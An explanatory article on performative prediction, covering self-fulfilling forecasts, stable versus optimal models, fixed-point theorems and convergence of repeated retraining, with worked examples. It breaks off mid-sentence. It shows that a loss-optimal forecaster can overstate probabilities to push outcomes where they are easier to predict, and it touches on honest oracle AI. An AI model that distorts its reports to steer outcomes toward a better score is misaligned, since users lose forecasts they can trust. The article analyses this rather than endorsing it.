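# Stable self-influencing predictions by AI: the roles of smoothness and randomization

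## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome or data it is about. Economists and sociologists have argued over such predictions since the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers have studied them under this name since 2020. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act, as "I apologize" does. The main puzzle is how a forecast can move an outcome and still agree with it. This raises three questions, and answering one rarely settles the others: whether a self-consistent forecast exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it is good for the people it affects.

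*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the subject into machine learning with the example of a credit score. A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments strain the borrower and make default more likely than it would be at the ordinary rate. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

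Bank runs are the classic example. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank in 1932 that was solvent until a rumor spread that it was not. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queues alarmed other depositors, and the withdrawals ruined the bank. A forecast of failure from a widely trusted AI system could start the same sequence, and depositors' own software might then speed it up. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The experts consulted for Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) thought that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such a run unlikely any time soon.

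### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The rumor about the bank was self-fulfilling. It was false at first and became true because people believed it. The traffic forecast is self-defeating, or self-negating, because belief in it makes it false. Merton contrasted both with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

Whether a forecast helps prevent or cause the outcome it predicts depends on how people respond to it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models that both flag patients at high risk. One estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission. The other estimates the chance of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as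 predicted.

A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to tell from a good one by looking only at the record. When depositors expect a bank to fail and it does, their withdrawals may have caused the failure, or the bank may have been insolvent anyway. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) therefore calls a belief self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome and at least some of the people involved mistake the cause. In a bank run, for example, the depositors may think they foresaw a collapse that they caused. Performative prediction is a broader notion that does not require this mistake. A forecaster may know exactly how the public will react and still have to decide what to publish.

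### Morgenstern's argument

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, held that economic forecasters could not escape this problem. In a 1928 book, he argued that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns forecasters were looking for, an objection unrelated to performativity. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) quotes the book's more radical objection, that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Businesses and investors read the forecast and change their plans, so it no longer describes the economy. If the forecaster allows for this reaction in advance, people will react to the new forecast too. Morgenstern compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, and thought that more players would make the problem worse.

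People do react to forecasts, but that does not make a correct public forecast impossible. Their reaction may help fulfill the forecast, as in the bank run, and even a contrary reaction may be mild enough for the forecaster to allow for. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to it. The detective story is an unusually bad case because Holmes wants to be wherever Moriarty does not expect him, so any single announcement of his destination will be wrong. Drivers and borrowers have no such motive to prove a forecast wrong. Where a response does flip like Holmes's, game theory's usual remedy is to randomize, and several forms of that remedy appear in the modern work.

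### Stable and optimal predictions

In the simplest setting, a forecaster publishes a single probability p for a single event. The response function f(p) gives the probability of the event once p is public. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p.

A machine-learning model makes many predictions at once, so Perdomo and colleagues work with distributions of data. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z = (x, y) be one data point, such as a borrower's financial features x and the outcome y, default or repayment. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying that model. Deployment can change the outcomes, as when a high interest rate causes a default. It can also change the features, and Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of customers who change their payment patterns to get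 a better score. The map is an idealization because it assumes that the deployed model is the only cause of change and that earlier deployments have no effect, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one data point. A common choice is squared error, (y − p)², where p is the model's prediction. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

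PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ affect a model's performative risk through both its predictions and the data D(θ) that it produces, so a model can be best in two different senses. A model is *performatively stable* if no other candidate would have had a lower loss on D(θ), which means that retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other candidate has a lower performative risk.

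A deployed model is stable if no other candidate would do better on the data that its deployment produced. It is optimal if no other candidate has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. A candidate that does worse on the deployed model's data may still have a lower performative risk, because deploying it would have made outcomes easier to predict. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one.

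Stability is much easier to verify than optimality. The operator collects data under current conditions, fits the best model to them and checks whether it beats the one in use. Optimality has no such check, because data gathered under one model do not generally show how another would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

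The same distinction applies to an "oracle AI", a proposed safe design that only makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats fixed points as the honest predictions and examines to what extent maximizing expected score gives a forecaster reason to report one.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the probability of heads after a forecast p is

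f(p) = 0.5 + 0.3p.

The response is self-fulfilling but weak, because raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by three. If a forecaster publishes 0.5, heads comes up 65% of the time. Correcting the forecast to 0.65 moves the probability again, to 0.695. The forecast equals the probability it produces when p = 0.5 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714.

Now score the forecasts by squared error. If heads has true probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

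(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the probability. The term q(1 − q) comes from the coin's own randomness, and no forecaster could remove it if q were fixed. It is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks as the coin gets more lopsided. Here q depends on p, so we replace q with f(p). The whole expression becomes 0.5 − 0.7p + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

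| Forecast published | Probability of heads afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.214 |
| 0.714 (stable) | 0.714 | 0.204 |
| 0.875 (optimal) | 0.7625 | 0.194 |
| 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The optimal forecast overstates the probability of heads by more than eleven percentage points. That error adds about 0.013 to the forecaster's penalty, but the exaggeration also pushes the coin further from even odds, which reduces the penalty by about 0.023, so the total is lower. Even forecasting heads with certainty, which is wrong one time in five, scores slightly better than the self-consistent forecast.

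The optimal forecast is not stable, however. When the forecast is 0.875, the coin lands heads 76.25% of the time, so a forecaster who retrained on the resulting data would switch to 0.7625. In the general version, θ is the distance of the forecast from one half, μ is the coin's lean when θ is zero, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which are equal only when ε is zero. The table uses μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.3.

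The gap can exist only if some error remains at the fixed point. If a forecast determined the outcome exactly, a self-consistent forecast would have no error and no other forecast could do better, which is why the question hardly arose for the economists of the 1950s. In machine learning some error nearly always remains, either because of chance, as with the coin, or because the available models may be unable to predict perfectly, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out.

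Neither forecast is necessarily good for the people concerned. If "heads" means "the borrower defaults", the forecast with the better score produces more defaults, about 76% against 71%. "Optimal" means optimal for the chosen loss. An operator who cares about the outcome can include it in the loss, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, but the loss then no longer measures accuracy alone.

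### Three meanings of smoothness

Many results in this field hold only if something is smooth, and the word covers three separate conditions.

One condition concerns the world and says that a small change in the prediction should cause only a small change in what happens. The weakest form of this condition is that the response function is continuous. Perdomo and colleagues use a stronger form, ε-sensitivity, which requires the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) to be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions as earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it is carried. For the coin, ε is 0.3. A bank that lends only below some cut-off score breaks continuity for the individual applicant, who either gets the loan or does not. Across a large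 population the data may still shift smoothly, because a slight change in the model moves only a few applicants across the cut-off.

A loss is smooth if its gradient, the slope that training follows, changes at a limited rate as the parameters or the data change. This is a property of the scoring formula, which the modeler chooses, and it implies nothing about how the public will react. Squared error is smooth because its slope in the forecast p is 2(p − y), where y is the outcome, but absolute error is not, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 as p passes y.

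The remaining condition concerns the tests that a critic applies to a set of forecasts. Perdomo represents a test as a weighting c(x, p) over cases and forecasts, and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If everything gets equal weight, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency. If only forecasts of exactly 0.7 get weight, it checks whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, which is the usual meaning of calibration. That second weighting is abrupt, since a forecast of 0.699 gets no weight. A smooth test would give 0.699 almost the same weight as 0.7.

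### Stating a probability and drawing one by chance

A probabilistic prediction states a probability, while a randomized prediction is one the forecaster draws by chance from several candidates. Publishing "50%" is probabilistic but not randomized. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin and announces 0 or 1 is making a randomized prediction, and each announcement expresses complete certainty.

With the biased coin above, both policies lead to heads 65% of the time because the response is linear, rising from 0.5 after an announcement of 0 to 0.8 after an announcement of 1. But the expected squared error is 0.25 for announcing 50% and 0.35 for the toss. When the response has a jump, the two policies can also produce different outcomes.

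Suppose a hospital gives follow-up care to every patient whose predicted risk of readmission is 0.5 or more, and that the true risk is 0.2 with this care and 0.7 without it. No single forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to a risk of 0.7 and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to a risk of 0.2. Now suppose the forecaster publishes 0.499 for a random 60% of patients and 0.500 for the rest. Half of all patients are then readmitted, and the average forecast is within 0.001 of that rate. These forecasts almost pass a smooth test, which can barely distinguish 0.499 from 0.500. They clearly fail an abrupt test, which can separate the two groups, because 70% of the patients rated 0.499 are readmitted, compared with 20% of those rated 0.500.

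Randomizing makes the predictions correct on average here, but neither published number is accurate. The hospital acts on the number drawn, so each patient still gets the response from one side of the jump or the other. Perdomo uses randomized predictions in this sense, where the outcome depends on the number drawn. This allows the response to jump anywhere, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range.

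## Why a continuous response guarantees a self-consistent prediction

If the risk in the hospital example had changed continuously with the forecast instead of jumping at 0.5, a self-consistent forecast would have existed. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved a similar result for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon proved one for election polls.

### One forecast of one event

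To prove that a self-consistent prediction exists for a single event, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the event's true probability exceeds the published forecast p. Since f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. At that point f(p) = p. On a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, and ends on or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal.

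Simon's case was a pollster whose published forecast sways voters. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote after a forecast of a tie, and every ten points added to the forecast lowers the candidate's support by two points, perhaps because some supporters stay at home. The candidate would then get 54% if the pollster published 55%, but a forecast of 54.2% would be correct. If voters instead prefer to back a winner, so that every ten points added to the forecast raises support by two points, the self-consistent forecast is 56.25%. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that scholars still dispute which of these effects is the norm. The proof applies to both because it uses only continuity and the fact that vote shares lie between 0 and 100%.

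Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity whose suppliers take account of a public price forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarizes their model as p = R(P), where P is the published price and p is the price that follows. If R is continuous and bounded, the argument above works on any interval that contains all the prices R can produce. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private prediction right, the one the forecaster does not announce.

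That conclusion is too optimistic about what forecasters know. As Palacio-Vera objects, a forecaster who wants to publish the self-consistent price must know R. But R depends on how much suppliers believe the forecast, so each degree of belief gives a different self-consistent price. Such a price may therefore exist without anyone being able to work it out.

There may also be more than one self-consistent prediction. Suppose that the probability of a bank failing after a forecast p is 3p² − 2p³. A forecast between 0 and 0.5 then leads to a failure probability lower than the forecast, while one between 0.5 and 1 leads to a higher one. The self-consistent forecasts are 0 (the bank is certain to survive), 0.5 and 1 (it is certain to fail). Depositors would strongly prefer the first, but the theorem gives no reason to choose it over the others.

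### Many forecasts and whole models

A navigation service forecasts traffic on many roads at once, and its forecast for one road affects the traffic on the others, so it cannot look for a crossing point one road at a time. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers relied on, covers this case. It states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lists of probabilities, one for each event, form such a set.

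A forecaster can break these conditions on the set just by refusing to publish certain numbers. If f(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent forecast is 1. A forecaster who never claims certainty has removed this boundary point from the set and has no self-consistent forecast left. If f(p) = 1 − p, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, so a forecaster who considers anything between 0.45 and 0.55 too vague to publish has none either.

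Perdomo and colleagues extended the result to machine-learning models. Several models may tie for the lowest loss on the data D(θ), so retraining assigns a set of models to each θ. Kakutani's theorem generalizes Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets. When its conditions hold, some θ belongs to its own set and is therefore performatively stable.

The proof of their Proposition 4.1 uses each of its assumptions. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, and the loss must be convex in θ and jointly continuous in θ and the data. The set of candidate models must be convex and compact, which here means closed and bounded.

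The sensitivity condition prevents the data from jumping when the model changes slightly. Combined with a continuous loss and a compact set, it gives retraining a form of continuity. If a sequence of models approaches a limit, and the models retrained on their data also approach a limit, then the second limit is a best model for the data that the first one produces. Any finite ε is enough for this. A large ε can stop retraining from converging, but it does not remove the stable point.

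Compactness matters because a stable forecast may not exist when forecasts can grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast θ that can be any real number and an outcome that always equals 1 + θ. With squared loss, each retraining raises the forecast by one, so no forecast is stable. If the forecaster may only choose numbers from 0 to 10, the forecast 10 is stable, because the outcome is then 11 and no permitted number is closer to it. That forecast is still wrong by one, so a stable forecast need not be accurate.

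If the loss is convex, averaging the parameters of two best models gives another best model. Without convexity, there can be gaps between the best models, and the point that would have been stable can lie in one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes picks a point on a line from 0 to 1, Moriarty goes to the same point, and Holmes then reconsiders, wanting to be as far from Moriarty as possible. Holmes's best choice is 1 if Moriarty is below 0.5 and 0 if Moriarty is above it. If Moriarty is at exactly 0.5, then 0 and 1 are equally good and 0.5 is the worst choice. So Holmes has no stable point, even though Moriarty's response is perfectly smooth. A smooth response alone therefore doesn't guarantee a stable model.

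It can also be hard to tell whether a realistic economy meets the conditions. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

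### A warning that no forecast can match

Suppose that officials receive a forecast p of a disaster and act if and only if p exceeds 0.4. Action always prevents the disaster, and without action it always happens. The response function is

f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 0.4, and f(p) = 0 if p > 0.4.

No single forecast is self-consistent. If the forecast is 0.4 or less, the officials do nothing and the disaster is certain, so the forecast should have been 1. If the forecast is higher, the officials act and the disaster is impossible, so the forecast should have been 0.

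Retraining does not help. A forecaster who starts by publishing 0 sees the disaster happen every time. On those data the average squared loss of a new forecast p is (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1. Once the forecaster publishes 1, the officials always act and the disaster never happens. The average loss is now p², so retraining returns 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Collecting more data in each round would not stop this, since every new forecast fits the latest data perfectly.

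Perdomo and colleagues use almost the same example, with the threshold at 0.5, to show that a stable model may not exist. Their version does have an optimal model, which forecasts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. With the threshold at 0.4, the forecaster's error is lowest for forecasts barely above 0.4, which are just high enough to make the officials act.

A self-consistent forecast can exist even when the response jumps. Let a be the probability of the disaster without action and b the probability with it. If a is 0.3 and b is 0, the response still jumps at 0.4, but a forecast of 0.3 is self-consistent because the officials do nothing and the disaster happens 30% of the time. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent because the officials act and the risk is then 0.6. A self-consistent forecast is missing only when a is above the threshold and b is not. This is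 awkward because officials usually want their action to reduce a risk that calls for a response to one that does not.

Continuity therefore guarantees a self-consistent forecast. A response with jumps may still have one, if its graph meets the diagonal, but this is not guaranteed.

Only a downward, self-defeating jump can prevent a self-consistent forecast, because the curve has to get from on or above the diagonal to on or below it. If f never falls as p rises, a self-consistent forecast exists however many jumps there are. Suppose that depositors empty a bank whenever the forecast of its failure exceeds 0.4, so that the probability of failure is 0.1 below the threshold and 0.9 above it. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are then self-consistent, so self-fulfilling jumps like this one can leave a forecaster with several correct forecasts to choose from.

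### One threshold or many

The warning example depends on a single threshold. Suppose instead that the forecast concerns the share of 1,000 towns that will flood. Each town puts up barriers if the forecast exceeds its own threshold, the barriers always work, and every town without them floods. If the thresholds lie evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the share of towns that flood is almost exactly

f(p) = (0.5 − p)/0.2 for p between 0.3 and 0.5.

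It is 1 below that range and 0 above it. The self-consistent forecast is 5/12, or about 0.417. Each town still reacts abruptly but moves the total by only a thousandth. The forecast matches the share of towns that flood but not the outcome in any particular town, since every town either floods for certain or stays dry.

This response still has 1,000 small jumps, so it is not strictly continuous. Simon's election also has jumps, because votes come in whole numbers. An approximate version of the proof still shows that if no jump is larger than δ, some forecast misses the outcome by at most δ. With a million voters who switch at different forecasts, the unavoidable error is about one vote in a million. If they all switch at the same forecast, a larger electorate does not reduce the error.

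Palacio-Vera models such a population in more detail. Each person has a threshold, and no one person can affect the total. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not, because the announcement coordinates people.

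With varied thresholds, a self-consistent forecast exists, but it may not be easy to find. In the flood example, the response is steep, so small errors grow. If the forecaster publishes 0.42, 40% of towns flood. If the forecaster then publishes 0.40, 50% flood, and publishing 0.50 after that leads to none. From there the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, as they did with a single official.

The smoothing can disappear if a government gives every town the same threshold, or if every town buys software with the same default setting, because the towns then all act at the same threshold, as a single decision-maker would.

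### What a Wisconsin school system shows about thresholds

A statewide school program offers a test of whether such a rule produces a jump. From 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran an early warning system that gave schools a risk score for every middle-school student, which estimated the student's chance of finishing high school on time. The system compared this score with a fixed cutoff, allowing a margin of about 0.03 either way. It labeled students high risk if their score was below about 0.755, low risk if it was above about 0.815, and moderate risk in between.

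The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, so the high-risk label ought to be self-defeating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below a cutoff. These students should be nearly alike except for their label, so if their graduation rates differ by more than the general trend in the scores would predict, the label is the likely cause.

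| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, and an effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the high-risk label excludes zero only at the much weaker confidence level of 75%, where it runs from about 1 to 9 points. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out that the system had no effect.

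*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) later described the finding more strongly, citing the study as empirical evidence that the likelihood of graduation "has a discontinuous jump" at the cutoff. The study estimated a jump but did not establish one. The paper's inequality is also misleading, because it compares all students above the cutoff with all students below it and puts the lower group's graduation rate far ahead. In Wisconsin, fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, against nearly 97% of low-risk students. Only a comparison right at the cutoff could show a jump there. The paper's proofs don't depend on this example, because its mathematical results hold for any response.

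The result may have been weak because schools did not treat the cutoff as a rule. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. If one school helped only students with the high-risk label while another went by the score or by teachers' impressions, the average response would have been fairly smooth despite the sharp cutoff in the software.

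Even a real jump of five points would probably not have ruled out a self-consistent forecast. Ruling one out would have required students near the cutoff to graduate more than 75.5% of the time under one label and less than that under the other. But the scores consistently understated students' chances. White students with scores of about 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White students with scores of about 0.6. Students near the cutoff therefore probably graduated more than 75.5% of the time under either label.

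### The effect of position in search results

A randomized experiment on search engines found a much clearer effect. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them, for instance by swapping the top two. They recorded the everyday searches of 85 participants from September 2023 to January 2024. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

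Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. The arrangement was random, so these differences reflect position rather than relevance. The participants, whom the researchers had contacted personally or by email, may not be typical users. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place shift in the United Kingdom in its antitrust case against Google.

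Position mattered less for advertisements in absolute terms. *Performative Power*, a 2022 paper, cites an earlier study of search advertising in which an ad got about 0.5 more clicks per hundred views in the top slot than in the next one. *Performative Power* reports this as a 21% increase over the lower slot's rate of only 2.3 clicks per hundred.

A ranking changes in discrete steps, so it cannot respond smoothly to small changes in a model. When two results have nearly equal scores, a tiny adjustment can swap them, and the result that loses first place may lose almost half its clicks. The swap is self-fulfilling, because the higher result gets more clicks partly due to its position. As with the bank, the likely problem is too many stable predictions. In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, and they describe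 all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Judging a ranking by clicks alone would therefore support any of them. Google's own order still had some merit, since its top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put it there.

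## When repeated retraining settles down

Publishing each outcome as the next forecast works for the biased coin, although in the flood example it led away from the self-consistent forecast. If the forecaster starts at θ = 0, a forecast of even odds, the next four rounds give 0.15, 0.195, 0.2085 and 0.2126, approaching the stable value of about 0.2143. After each round, 30% of the previous distance to that value remains, so eleven rounds bring θ within a millionth of it.

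Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization, or RRM. In each round the operator deploys a model, collects the data it produces and fits the best model to those data alone:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The map G turns one model into the next, and a stable model is one that G returns unchanged. For the coin, G(θ) = 0.15 + 0.3θ. RRM idealizes real retraining by assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Each round is also a real deployment, so every unfinished model affects people. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an operator who can simulate the public's response in enough detail can avoid this by running the rounds on a computer first.

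### The influence ratio

Whether RRM converges depends on how strongly the model changes the data and how strongly the data then change the next model. Three numbers measure these effects.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, for a given change in the model. A coin with a 65% chance of heads and one with a 68% chance are 0.03 apart, because 3% of the probability must move from tails (0) to heads (1). Raising θ by 0.1 moves the biased coin's distribution this far, so its ε is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3.

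Joint smoothness, β, is the most the gradient of the loss can change when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit. The gradient of squared error is 2(θ − y), so β = 2.

Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum amount of upward curvature. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, for all θ and θ′,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The first two terms on the right describe the line (or plane) tangent to the loss at θ′, and the last term requires the loss to rise above this tangent at least as fast as a parabola. Squared error has γ = 2, while a linear loss such as yθ has γ = 0.

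Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues combines the three numbers. For any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

We call εβ/γ the influence ratio, ρ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. For the coin, ρ = 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.3, which is exactly the share of the distance between two models that remains after each round.

An operator cannot reduce the ratio ρ just by changing units. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) give the example of doubling the scale of the parameters. This halves both ε and the loss's smoothness in the data, but it also divides γ by four, so ρ stays the same.

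### Why retraining brings models together

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from θ and θ′, respectively. Let L(φ) be the average loss of a candidate model φ on the data D(θ), and L′(φ) its average loss on D(θ′). Then a minimizes L, and b minimizes L′.

Strong convexity gives two inequalities for L. The curvature condition, applied at b, gives

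L(a) − L(b) ≥ (a − b)·∇L(b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

Since a is the minimum of L, moving from a to b must also raise the loss by a certain amount:

L(b) − L(a) ≥ (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

Adding the two lines cancels the left-hand sides and leaves

−(a − b)·∇L(b) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

If L is a landscape, the ground at b falls toward a, and it falls more steeply the farther away a is.

On the landscape L′, however, b is the lowest point, so the ground there cannot fall toward a. In symbols, (a − b)·∇L′(b) ≥ 0. Adding this to the previous line gives

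(a − b)·(∇L′(b) − ∇L(b)) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

The two gradients at b must therefore differ by at least γ‖a − b‖.

But the two average gradients cannot differ by much, because both are taken at the same model, b, and only the data differ. Moving one data point by a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd. The earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the average gradient changes by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, state this step as a separate lemma for any two distributions. Combining the two bounds gives γ‖a − b‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem.

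When ρ is below 1, G is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. Each jump from one model to the next is at most ρ times as long as the jump before, so the jumps have a finite total length and the models approach a limit. That limit is stable. There cannot be a second stable model at a distance d from it, because G would leave both in place but also bring them within ρd of each other, which is less than d.

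If θ* is the stable model, then after t rounds

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

This is geometric convergence, which optimization papers usually call linear. It can still be slow. If the coin's ratio were 0.9 and the forecaster started equally far from the stable value, getting within a millionth of it could take 117 rounds, or almost ten years for a bank that retrains once a month.

The continuity-based fixed-point theorems guarantee a stable model for any finite sensitivity, but they require a bounded set of candidates and allow several stable models. Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one stable model and needs no such bound, but it requires weak influence. The bank with three self-consistent forecasts (0, 0.5 and 1) cannot meet this requirement. Its response curve has a slope of 1.5 in the middle, so ρ is 1.5. The outcome there depends on the starting point, so a forecaster who begins at 0.49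 drifts toward forecasting certain survival, while one who begins at 0.51 drifts toward forecasting certain failure.

### How retraining can miss a stable model

Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any one of the theorem's assumptions can make retraining fail. Their simplest counterexample drops strong convexity. The loss is βyθ, where θ can be any number from −1 to 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. On the data that θ produces, a candidate φ therefore has the loss

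βεθφ.

This is lowest at φ = −1 if θ is positive and at φ = 1 if θ is negative. Starting from 1, RRM therefore produces −1, 1, −1 and so on forever. Starting closer to zero does not stop the oscillation, because even θ = 0.001 gives −1 at the next step.

A navigation service that divides drivers between two roads could behave this way. Let θ = 1 mean that it sends everyone right, θ = −1 everyone left, and θ = 0 half each way. The busier road is slower, and the right-hand road's extra delay compared with the left is y = εθ. The average delay per driver increases with yθ. If the right-hand road was even slightly slower yesterday, the best plan for yesterday's data sends everyone left.

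The even split is stable, because no other split would have done better on data where both roads are equally fast. The loss is convex, the response is continuous and the set of candidates is closed and bounded, so the existence theorem guarantees a stable point. But retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. Even if retraining starts there, it may leave, because all candidates tie on those data and it could return any of them. A stable model can therefore exist without retraining finding it. Weakening the influence doesn't help, since with γ = 0 the service swings between the extremes even if ε is one in a million.

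Perdomo and colleagues also show that if ε is below 1 and the candidates are bounded, RRM can be made to converge by adding a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for departing from a reference model θ₀, provided α is large enough. The penalty adds the missing curvature, but it can also move the stable point. Suppose the navigation service takes "everyone right" as its reference and sets α to 2βε. Retraining then settles at θ = 2/3, which sends five-sixths of the drivers down the slower road.

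Another counterexample keeps strong convexity and drops smoothness. The outcome is again εθ, and the loss is

C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

which has a kink where yθ = −1. With γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.1, RRM starting from 2 alternates between 2 and −5, although θ = 1/11 is stable. The kink is not the whole cause. The large constant C makes the gradient react violently to the data, so even with the kink rounded off, β would be at least 100 and ρ at least 10.

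The last counterexample uses squared loss, which is smooth and strongly convex, but the prediction influences the outcome too strongly. The outcome is 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, no stable point exists, as in the earlier example of a forecast that rises by one forever. With ε = 2, θ = −1 is stable, but RRM starting from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Even if RRM starts at −1.01, its distance from −1 doubles every round.

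### A simulation with loan applicants

These counterexamples may not be typical of what happens when ρ is 1 or more. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, in which loan applicants try to game a bank's credit-scoring model. Their data came from a public dataset and covered 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had 10 features, and applicants could alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had.

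The bank used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. Each applicant wanted a low score but paid a cost that grew with the square of the change. The best compromise is to shift the three features from x to

x − εθ,

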